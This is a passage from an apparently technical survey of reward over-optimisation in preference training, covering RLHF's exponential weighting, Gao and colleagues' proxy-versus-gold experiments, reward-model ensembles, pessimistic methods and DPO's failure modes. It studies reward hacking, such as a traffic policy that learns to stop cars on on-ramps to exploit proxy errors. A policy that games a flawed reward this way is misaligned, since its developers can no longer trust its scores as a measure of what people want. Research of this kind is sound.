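| 0.3 | 1.95 | −0.02 | 1.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | −1.18 | 2.00 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | −0.002 | 2.00 | under 0.000001 |

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) applies the same identity to the probability of a set of hard cases. A smaller exponent slows the movement of probability into that set, but without some information about which cases are hard, it cannot guarantee that the movement stops or reverses.

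Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under exponential weighting and several related methods, the mean of any bounded true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise as optimisation gets stronger. This claim is too strong, because it fails if we add a fourth response to the example, with a reference probability of 10^−12, a learned score of 5 and a true reward of 3. The mean true reward then peaks at about 1.95, drops to about −1.9 at β = 0.1 and climbs to almost 3 at β = 0.05. The claim does hold if the true reward rises with the learned score up to some point and falls beyond it, which seems a reasonable description of a reward model that fails only at the highest scores.

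Adding up the changes from the reference model onwards gives a formula for the total change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves it for any property g of a response:

E_target[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(U/β)) / Z

Here the covariance is over the reference model's responses. For instance, flattery becomes more common if flattering responses have a higher average weight than the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for rewards and uses it to predict the result of ideal training from samples of the reference model alone. The estimate converges as the number of samples grows, but it can miss the faults that matter most. In the three-response example, 8,000 samples have less than a 1% chance of including the faulty response. Without it, the predicted true reward at β = 0.1 is about 2, but the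 actual value is −2.

### The experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues established the pattern experimentally in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family that are small by current standards. Their gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the winner. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The labels contained no random noise, so the gap between proxy and gold came from what the proxies had failed to learn.

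They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero in all but one experiment. The other was best-of-n, which leaves the policy untrained, draws n responses from it and keeps the one with the highest score. Both led to over-optimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d (a − b · d)

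reinforcement learning: d (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but their β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the gain is largest at a quarter of the KL divergence at which it disappears. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 14% of the KL divergence at which it disappears, and it declines more slowly after the peak.

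Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms, and they concede that the second fails near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Changing the proxy moved the peak in gold reward. Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and in reinforcement learning their size affected almost only b, the constant that controls the decline. More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not help, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a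 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

In the remaining experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. At a given distance, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward. This is what one would expect if β only sets the distance, although they warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

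These experiments fit the signal view well but don't test exponential weighting directly. With a penalty of zero, the target policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and no run came close to doing that. The gold reward therefore fell before the policy reached its target, and the covariance identity applies only to the extent that PPO's path resembles a series of ideal policies with shrinking β. Best-of-n has no β and still over-optimises, but it also strongly favours the highest scores, so its results don't rule out that this strong preference is part of the problem.

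### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the scores would not explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward V plus independent noise, and that V and the noise are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average, Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(noise)] points of gold reward, or half a point if the variances are equal. The gold reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, which agrees with what Kwa and colleagues later proved for independent, light-tailed errors.

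Gao and colleagues therefore suspect a different kind of error, in which a pattern that held in the comparisons does not hold elsewhere. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the labeller compared. The covariance can turn negative in this case.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?". The table shows the answers that best-of-n selected using a small proxy with 12 million parameters.

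| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on individual prompts like this one don't follow the smooth average curve. The gold model also gives the pothole a higher score than the sponge, the usual answer to the riddle, so its scores aren't a perfect guide to what people want. The experiments measure the proxy's errors relative to the gold model, but not the gold model's errors relative to people.

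If the gold reward falls because the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data, new comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new reward model at each of k equal stages of the run. Their formula then predicts a final gold reward higher by b · d · log k. This prediction, which they did not test, assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances covered in the stages sum to d.

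### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, in which the highest gold reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They start from an idealised model in which the gold rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are suitable answers to any given prompt. A policy can't do better than pick the best of those 2pM responses, so its average gain is at most

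σ √(2 log(1 + 2pM))

A policy within K nats of the reference model can also gain at most σ√(2K). The smaller limit applies, so the best KL budget is roughly log(pM). Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that budget by only about 2.3 nats.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the formula when they added noise to the labels. The experiment therefore firmly establishes that peak gold reward grows slowly with data, but it only weakly supports the exact formula.

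They obtained nearly the same results with exponential weighting, calculating the weights exactly over 8,192 stored responses per prompt without training a policy. The peak rose with the amount of data although the form of the weighting stayed the same, which supports the signal view more directly than any PPO run can. However, the stored responses limit the test, because a distribution over 8,192 of them can't be more than about 9 nats from the uniform one, and the pool will rarely contain a one-in-a-million fault.

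### Checking one reward model with another

Outside such experiments there is no gold model, but one learned reward model can be used to check another. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies against one model and scored them with both. The two scores rose together at first, but later the model not used in training gave lower scores than the other. This check can reveal errors that come from a particular set of comparisons, but not errors that both halves share.

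Coste and colleagues (2023) used several reward models during training in Gao and colleagues' synthetic setting, with and without 25% label noise, and found that this reduced over-optimisation. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, describe two of the versions that Coste and colleagues tried. One gives each response the lowest score from any of the models, and the other lowers the score according to how much the models disagree. Suppose four of five reward models correctly score the faulty response at −2 and the fifth gives it a 4. The lowest score is −2, and even the plain average is only −0.8, so the faulty response no longer outranks the good one.

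Ensembles of reward models improve the learned signal without changing the objective. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained policy's reward and the ideal value in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many models. But if all five models give the faulty response a 4, neither averaging their scores nor taking the minimum helps. Dai and colleagues point to shared errors of this kind on responses unlike the training data, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it.

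### Responses unlike the training data

Later work has focused on such responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a policy learned to stop cars indefinitely on motorway on-ramps. Human drivers almost never do this, so the proxy tracked the true reward well on ordinary driving but failed on this behaviour. The proposed remedy is to change the objective so that it penalises a policy for reaching situations that are unlikely under the original policy.

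Dai and colleagues measured the same effect in language models. They trained a network to predict the next token in the responses of the preference dataset, and called a response supported if every one of its tokens was possible according to that network. The share of the policy's responses that were unsupported grew during RLHF. They then paired the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy ranked 75.91% of the supported pairs the same way as the gold model, about the same rate as on ordinary test data, but only 58.10% of the unsupported pairs.

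This is good evidence that the signal deteriorates as the policy moves. It doesn't by itself explain a fall in gold reward, since 58% is still better than chance. Under the pairwise formula, gold reward falls only if the mistakes are larger, or involve more probable responses, than the correct rankings.

Dai and colleagues' remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO), changes how the reinforcement-learning algorithm estimates the expected reward after each token during training. If a token is unsupported, BSPO replaces the estimate with the lowest possible value; otherwise it leaves the estimate unchanged. In theory, the policy then improves steadily until it reaches the best policy that uses only supported tokens. A single network predicts both the score and the next token, so the method needs little extra computation. They report that BSPO prevented over-optimisation better than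 the methods they compared it with.

BSPO changes the signal by overriding the reward model's score wherever the data give no basis for it. Unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't penalise a response merely because the reference model rarely produced it. It does depend on the cutoff chosen between rare and unsupported tokens, because a network of this kind never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. BSPO would also rule out any good response that needed a token the comparisons never contained.

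### Pessimism about uncertain scores

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying mistake as a lack of pessimism. RLHF and DPO treat the estimated reward as exact. If response A scores slightly higher than response B but its score is much less certain, both methods prefer A, although B is the safer choice. A pessimistic method lowers each score according to its uncertainty.

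Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive such a method from an imaginary contest. An adversary chooses the reward model and tries to give the policy a low average reward, but also has to fit the comparisons. It can therefore freely assign a response a low reward only where the data contain little information about that response. The developer looks for the policy that does best against this adversary. In practice, the problem reduces to minimizing the DPO loss plus a term that trains the model to imitate good responses, such as the preferred ones in the dataset. The paper calls this method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

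They illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, and the data contain one comparison, in which A beats B. The DPO loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, however A and C share the rest, so a policy that gives C half of the time has the same loss as one that always gives A. Adding the imitation term breaks the tie in favour of always giving A.

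The RPO paper also observes that β in the DPO loss changes only the size of the adjustment that each training example causes, whereas the imitation term changes its direction. For DPO, this is close to the whole view that errors in the learned signal cause over-optimisation. RPO changes the signal in the theoretical contest, but in practice the developer changes the loss.

RPO's guarantee, like χPO's, depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. However, both guarantees assume that the developer knows the distribution the responses came from, or has a model close to it, which is often untrue. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't obtain.

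Barla and colleagues remove this assumption with a method called PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization). It divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each, using a version of the DPO loss that encourages slightly smaller gaps between winners and losers. After a correction that puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them assigns it. Suppose three policies' corrected probabilities are 50%, 60% and 70% for a good response, and 0.1%, 40% and 0.2% for a faulty one. The minimums are 50% and 0.1%, so the good response becomes 500 times as probable as the faulty one, even though one policy gave the faulty response 40%.

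Normalising these minimums over all possible responses is infeasible, but rejection sampling can draw from the distribution they define exactly. The program draws a response from one of the policies, accepts it with a probability that falls as the other policies disagree more, and tries again if it rejects the response. Prompts on which the policies agree less therefore take longer to answer.

PEPO has the same kind of guarantee, but only for the tabular setting, where the method learns a separate probability for every response to every prompt. The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to neural networks. Barla and colleagues also report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

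PEPO's final policy is the ordinary RLHF target for the most pessimistic of the learned rewards, with the same KL penalty and the same exponent 1/β. It protects against over-optimisation by lowering the scores, whereas χPO gets a similar kind of protection by changing the penalty. Exponential weighting is therefore compatible with a guarantee against over-optimisation, at least in the tabular setting.

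### Why the weighting is still a cause

No real reward model ranks every pair correctly, and the damage its errors do depends on the method that uses the model. In the three-response example, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.99995 over the reference model's responses, yet the remaining error ruins the policy at β = 0.1. This happens because the formula for the total change contains the covariance of the true reward with exp(U/β) instead of U. As β falls, the few highest-scoring responses dominate that covariance, no matter how accurate the scores are for the rest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues likewise find that the gap between training on the proxy and training on the gold reward grows as the errors get larger and as the KL penalty gets weaker.

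Exponential weighting also favours uncertain responses, which is the opposite of pessimism. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers what happens if we average a response's weight over all the rewards it might have. The result is the same as if the response had the reward

β log E[exp(r/β)]

and this is never below the average reward. If the uncertainty is normal with standard deviation s, the bonus is s²/(2β). For s = 0.5, that is 0.125 points at β = 1 and 1.25 points at β = 0.1.

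The same arithmetic applies to an ordinary reward model, which gives each response a single score, if a very large group of responses has independent scoring errors of this size. At β = 1, the group as a whole receives about 13% more weight than it would with exact scores. At β = 0.1, it receives about 270,000 times more. If the reward model is least accurate on responses that are also worse on average, the policy moves towards bad responses even though the scores are too low as often as they are too high. A developer could cancel the extra weight by lowering the scores, but the right correction depends on β, so the signal and the weighting can't be repaired entirely separately.

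A developer also has to decide whether it is easier to collect more comparisons or to change β. If the peak gold reward is proportional to the square root of log M, as in Aouad and colleagues' idealised limit, doubling it would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion, for example. Changing β is far easier. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a softened version of best-of-n. The strongest selection is best when the reward is exact, but when it is imperfect, an intermediate strength balances improvement against error.

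The claim that the exponent only sets how far the policy moves is correct for a fixed set of scores and a KL penalty, because changing β then moves the ideal policy along a single curve. With the KL penalty, only better scores can give a better curve. A different penalty also changes the curve, as the χPO calculations for the three-response example showed, and the new curve can have a higher peak even with the same faulty scores. Gao and colleagues varied only the strength of the KL penalty, so their finding that it acts like early stopping doesn't show whether another form of weighting would do better.

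## The view that trained models do not reach the target

The formulas so far describe a policy that maximises its objective exactly. Real training runs have limited data and steps, and their networks cannot represent every distribution. If training ends far from the target, the target's shape may explain little about the result. This view is strongest for DPO, because its loss depends on only two responses at a time.

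### What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

Both responses in a pair can lose probability as long as the rejected response loses more. In the earlier RPO example, the reference model gives responses A and B 45% each and C 10%, and labellers have compared only A and B. The table shows the loss at β = 0.1 for a comparison that A won.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 |
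| A gains | 89.91% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.406 |
| C gains | 1% | 0.001% | 98.999% | 0.406 |
| C gains more | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 99.9% | 0.224 |

The two middle policies have the same loss because A is 1,000 times as probable as B in both. The last policy has the lowest loss, although it gives the preferred response only once in 1,000 answers.

That policy's implicit reward for C is 0.84 points higher than for A, which corresponds to a predicted 70% win rate for C over A, although no labeller compared the two. Every DPO policy is the target for its own implicit rewards, so it can only miss the target for people's actual preferences. We could equally well call such a miss an error in the learned signal.

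The loss allows C to end up with most of the probability, but training does not necessarily produce that result. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent raises A's, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so C loses probability. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update that raises A's probability relative to B's can also raise C's.

### How a preferred response can lose probability

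Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse a simple bag-of-words model with shared parameters, which draws every word independently from the same list of probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the list contains only "the", "cat" and "dog", all equally probable at first, and that every response has two words. People prefer "the cat" to "the dog" in 80% of comparisons. Both responses contain "the", so DPO leaves its parameter unchanged. It raises the parameter for "cat" and lowers the one for "dog" until the gap between the two responses fits the 80% preference.

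| | "the cat" | "the dog" | "cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| β = 1 | 16% | 4% | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 15% | 0.9% | 58% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | 99.8% |

The preferred response gains probability when β = 1, but when β = 0.1 its probability falls almost to zero and the policy nearly always writes "cat cat", a response no labeller has seen.

Fisch and colleagues prove that in such a model, each training step lowers an upper limit on the preferred response's probability. The probability moves to strings that repeat the word whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one. This happens fastest when the two responses are nearly alike, so early stopping is a compromise, because by the time the model has learned from pairs that differ a lot, it may have damaged its probabilities for pairs that differ little.

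A real language model generates each word based on the previous ones, so it can separate two responses in better ways than by repeating a word. But Fisch and colleagues note that preferred responses also lost probability in practice in several earlier studies.

### Implicit rewards that grow without limit

In the example above, DPO stops once it matches the 80% preference. Most real pairs have only one label, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, for the reason Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gave. Fisch and colleagues consider the case where no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter. They prove that, at any β above zero, a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives every losing response a probability of zero and every winning response some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

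The proof shows that the loss allows this collapse, but not that training produces it. If each response had its own parameter, gradient descent would raise the probabilities of the preferred responses.

Fisch and colleagues add that β can slow the drift towards infinite rewards but cannot change where it ends. This is true if training continues indefinitely. In a run of ordinary length, β also affects how far the policy moves before it fits the labels to a given degree. At β = 0.1, the gap must reach 29 nats for the policy to predict a label with 95% confidence, and 69 nats for 99.9%. At β = 1, the figures are 2.9 and 6.9 nats.

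### Training the policy on a reward model's scores

The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose is reward model distillation. It trains an ordinary reward model first, then trains the policy to reproduce the differences between its scores. For each pair of responses, it minimises

( r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log [π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] + β log [π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)] )²

A reward model's scores are finite, so the best gap, which equals the score difference divided by β, is also finite. If the pairs cover all possible responses, the policy that minimises this loss is the RLHF target, with the usual exponent 1/β. Distillation therefore keeps the exponentially weighted target and is meant to reach it more reliably.

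However, the squared loss still depends only on the gap between the two responses in each pair, so with a limited set of pairs both responses can lose probability. A pessimistic version adds KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes large when the policy gives little probability to responses that the reference model often produces. Another version uses several reward models and fits the policy to whichever is closest to the policy's current implicit rewards.

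Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on the TL;DR summaries, using one reward model, the oracle, both to relabel every comparison and as the gold reward. They selected training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the time, so that length was a misleading sign of quality in some sets. All models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and β ranged from 0.01 to 100.

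When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distillation method earned higher oracle scores than DPO and IPO, and the version with several reward models generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model was best. Adding the pessimistic term directly to DPO also makes the best gap finite, but did no better than the distillation methods. So finite gaps alone probably don't explain the improvement, and the reward model's scores seem to matter too.

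In the version with several reward models, Fisch and colleagues also knew in advance which flaw to guard against, as developers rarely would. They trained the five reward models on subsets with different shares of long winners. When they instead used several checkpoints from one reward model's training run, they saw no gain.

The differences were small on helpfulness comparisons without an added bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, the model distilled from several reward models beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the model distilled from one and 64.2% for DPO. When compared directly, DPO and distillation from one reward model each won 48.2% of the time. If DPO's implicit rewards drifted in this experiment, the drift did little measurable harm.

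### Limited reward models and limited policies

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies even with unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the best policies each method can produce when the networks have limited capacity. They judge each policy by the RLHF objective, calculated with the true scores.

| Can the reward model represent the true scores? | Can the policy represent the target? | Result |
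|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the target |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can do better |

An example with three responses shows how large the difference can be. A and B are equally good, and people prefer each of them to C in 80% of comparisons. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. The policy is constrained so that C's log-probability must lie exactly halfway between A's and B's. The ideal target gives A and B a probability of about one half each, and C a probability of almost zero.

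DPO doesn't change the policy at all. Raising A above C lowers B below C by the same amount, so the comparisons of A with C and of B with C cancel out. Shi and colleagues show that this happens at every β and for any difference in reward. RLHF does suppress C, but only by giving up A or B as well. At β = 0.1, the best policy the model can represent gives one of the two good responses more than 99.999% of the time, although the ideal target splits almost evenly between the two.

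Shi and colleagues also ran experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the exact reward, it outperformed an online form of DPO, which collects new comparisons during training. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO did better. The models are small, but both results agree with the theory.

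With limited data, DPO can do worse than RLHF even if both the reward model and the policy have enough capacity. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a DPO policy has to choose each token, and the value of a token depends on how the reference model would continue. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which only k of d features affect people's preferences. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, but DPO's only in proportion to d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 345/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

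### When the reference model favours the loser

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue the same objective only if every pair in the data satisfies

log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)] > −(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) / β

For an 80% preference, the winner can therefore be up to about a million times less probable than the loser under the reference model at β = 0.1 (the 13.9 nats from before), but only up to four times less probable at β = 1.

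If the reference model exceeds the limit, the RLHF target also makes the loser more probable than the winner. For example, if the left-hand side is −20, the target raises it by 13.9 to −6.1, which still leaves the loser about 460 times as probable as the winner. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then have different objectives, but their formulas don't support this for ideal training. If 80% of the labels favour the winner, the DPO loss is also lowest at −6.1. The limit only determines whether this shared target ranks the pair correctly. The methods do diverge if the pair has only one label, because DPO then keeps raising the winner's probability relative to the loser's and would eventually make the winner more probable.

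Yang and colleagues correct the ranking by adding a margin to the DPO loss. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark based on users' queries, their version of Llama 3 8B Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons, while the DPO version won 28.9%. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points.

The reference model often ranks pairs wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, report that even a reference model already trained with SimPO, another preference method, misranks about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback. They argue that DPO shrinks its updates on such pairs too soon, which they call premature satisfaction. In their example, β = 1 and the winner's log-probability minus the loser's is −3 under the reference model. Once training has raised this difference to −1, the loser is still more probable, but the factor that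 scales DPO's update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

Whether this is premature depends on the true preference. If people prefer the winner in 80% of comparisons, the target's difference is −1.6, so a policy at −1 has already passed its target. With β = 0.1, the factor at −1 would still be 0.45, and the target's difference would be 10.9. The problem in this example is that the exponent is too small, rather than that the policy fails to reach the target.

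### Why reinforcement learning stops short

Reinforcement learning can take an impractically long time to reach a narrow target. Suppose again that A and B start out equally probable, people prefer A in 80% of comparisons, and β = 0.1, so the target gives A a probability of 99.9999%. If gradient ascent adjusts a single parameter, the log-odds of A, the size of each update is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities, so updates shrink as B becomes rare. Moving from 99% to 99.99% takes about 170 times as long as moving from 50% to 99%.

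Further training also gains little, because at 99% the policy is already less than 0.01 points below the maximum of the objective. If a developer stops there, the policy gives B about 10,000 times as often as the target does. In this case, stopping early preserves some variety, and the policy narrows less than it would if it reached the target.

### Binary rewards and narrowing without a narrow target

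*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines training in which a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. Because correct answers all receive the same reward, the target keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model, and lowering β only reduces the share of wrong ones. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

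Dymetman notes that such training often makes models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, sometimes falling below the original model. The ideal target cannot explain this, because under it the share of correct answers rises on every prompt, and so does the chance of at least one success in any number of attempts. Some developers also drop the KL penalty. Every policy that is always correct then maximises the reward, and which one the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

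Dymetman's explanation starts from the fact that, within any limited class of policies, the one with the highest objective has the lowest KL(π ‖ π*). When β is small, this divergence rises steeply if the policy gives wrong answers, but only moderately if it omits correct ones. In an example with three correct answers and two wrong ones, one policy is correct 93% of the time and otherwise closely matches the filtered model. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.064, the second, narrower policy has the higher objective.

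In a small experiment, Dymetman trained a policy to write sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The original model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third can't depend directly on the first.

| β | Correct answers under the ideal target | Most common outputs of the trained policy |
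|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0,0,0 (37%), the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0,0,0 (63%), 1,1,1 (20%), 2,2,2 (14%) |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0,0,0 (97%) |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0,0,0 (99.6%) |

The filtered model assigns about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences whose tokens are not all the same, but the trained policy almost never produces them at small β.

Some of this narrowing is a reasonable compromise. Among policies of this limited kind, the one that best covers the filtered model's answers is correct only 39% of the time. But the limits on the policy can't explain the final collapse onto 0,0,0. A policy that picks a first token and copies it twice is also always correct, covers three sequences and can stay closer to the original model. It therefore has a higher objective value at any β than always answering 0,0,0, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

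Dymetman found further evidence of this problem with a policy that could represent the filtered model. At small β, gradient ascent still collapsed to a narrow solution because the early push towards correct answers was so strong. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The same mechanism might explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model settled on either 1 or 2 when its target included both. Language models condition on all the preceding text and can represent far more than the policy in the table, so the path of training may matter more for them than limits on what they can represent.

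### Predicting the direction of change

Defenders of the exponential account can reply that β affects the updates throughout training, whether or not the policy reaches its target. For DPO, this follows from the gradient. If people prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, the average push on the gap between their log density ratios is proportional to

β · (0.8 − σ(β · gap))

The push is positive until the gap reaches its target value and negative beyond it. It falls to half its initial strength at a gap of 0.62 nats if β = 1, 6.2 nats if β = 0.1 and 62 nats if β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the push continue to a larger gap, even if training stops before the gap reaches its target.

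In reinforcement learning, any step that improves the objective also brings the policy closer to the target in KL divergence, even if the policy is limited. But at the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The first steps therefore depend only on the scores, and β begins to matter only as the policy moves away from the reference model. β affects how far the policy moves more than its initial direction.

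A policy can move closer to the target in KL divergence while moving away from it in other respects. In Dymetman's experiment, the trained policy first approached the filtered model's distribution and then moved away from it as β became smaller. At small β, about 67% of its probability was in the wrong place, although a policy of the same limited kind could have reduced this to 37%. In Shi and colleagues' three-response example, DPO's policy did not move at all. The target is also not a reliable guide to responses that the comparisons leave out, such as "cat cat".

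Even there, the size of the exponent matters. The preferred answer "the cat" almost vanished only at β = 0.1, which required the largest gap. Huang and colleagues' experiment on summaries suggests that β matters in ordinary training runs too, since DPO did far worse at β = 0.005 than at β = 0.05 after a single pass through the comparisons. This result doesn't show how close either policy was to its target, but it would be hard to explain if the exponent didn't affect where training ends.

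## What happens when the weighting is changed

All four views can explain why a model gets worse with more preference training, so another example of the decline doesn't help us choose between them. Experiments that change the weighting are more useful because the views predict different results for them.

If the learned scores are correct and training reaches its target, lowering β makes the policy narrower but never reduces its gold reward. If the scores contain errors, the gold reward can rise and then fall as β decreases. That fall can be attributed to the errors or to the weighting that magnifies them. If training stays far from its target, the gold reward can also rise and then fall within a single run, with β fixed.

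To tell whether over-optimisation comes only from errors in the learned reward or also from exponential weighting magnifying them, the developer has to replace the exponential with a less steep weighting. If the steepness contributes, the gold reward should peak higher, or fall less, at the same KL divergence from the reference model. If only the errors matter, every method that strongly favours high learned scores should over-optimise in much the same way.

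The developer can also keep the exponent and change the training procedure. If the target alone explains over-optimisation, the old and new procedures should produce the same amount of it, provided both runs come close to the target.

### Lowering β in DPO, IPO and SLiC

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β for each of three losses. Each training run made one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

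Two of the losses were DPO and IPO. The other, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), stops pushing once the winner's log density ratio exceeds the loser's by 1/β. The table shows the gap in nats at which each loss is lowest for a single pair of responses at β = 0.1. (This version of IPO asks for twice the gap of the original at the same β.)

| Loss | 55% prefer the winner | 80% prefer the winner | Only one label |
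|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 13.9 | Unlimited |
| IPO | 1.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| SLiC | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every finite gap in the table is proportional to 1/β, so all three losses make the winner's advantage exponential in 1/β. Only DPO makes that advantage a power of the preference odds. SLiC's target gap is the same however large the majority is.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as smaller values of β let the policy move further from the reference model. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, which suggests that the decline doesn't depend on raising preference odds to a power. IPO over-optimised less, and hardly at all with the largest model. But its policy also stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, so IPO's gentler treatment of near-unanimous preferences may not fully explain the difference.

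The timing of the decline is harder to explain by the exponent alone. In most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs with a small β, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined while the KL divergence kept growing, although the exponent stayed the same throughout. A small β may still have contributed by allowing the policy to keep moving away from the reference policy.

The formula d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in the divergence itself. Gao and colleagues had found this formula for reinforcement learning. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the fit doesn't establish that DPO and reinforcement learning fail for the same reason.

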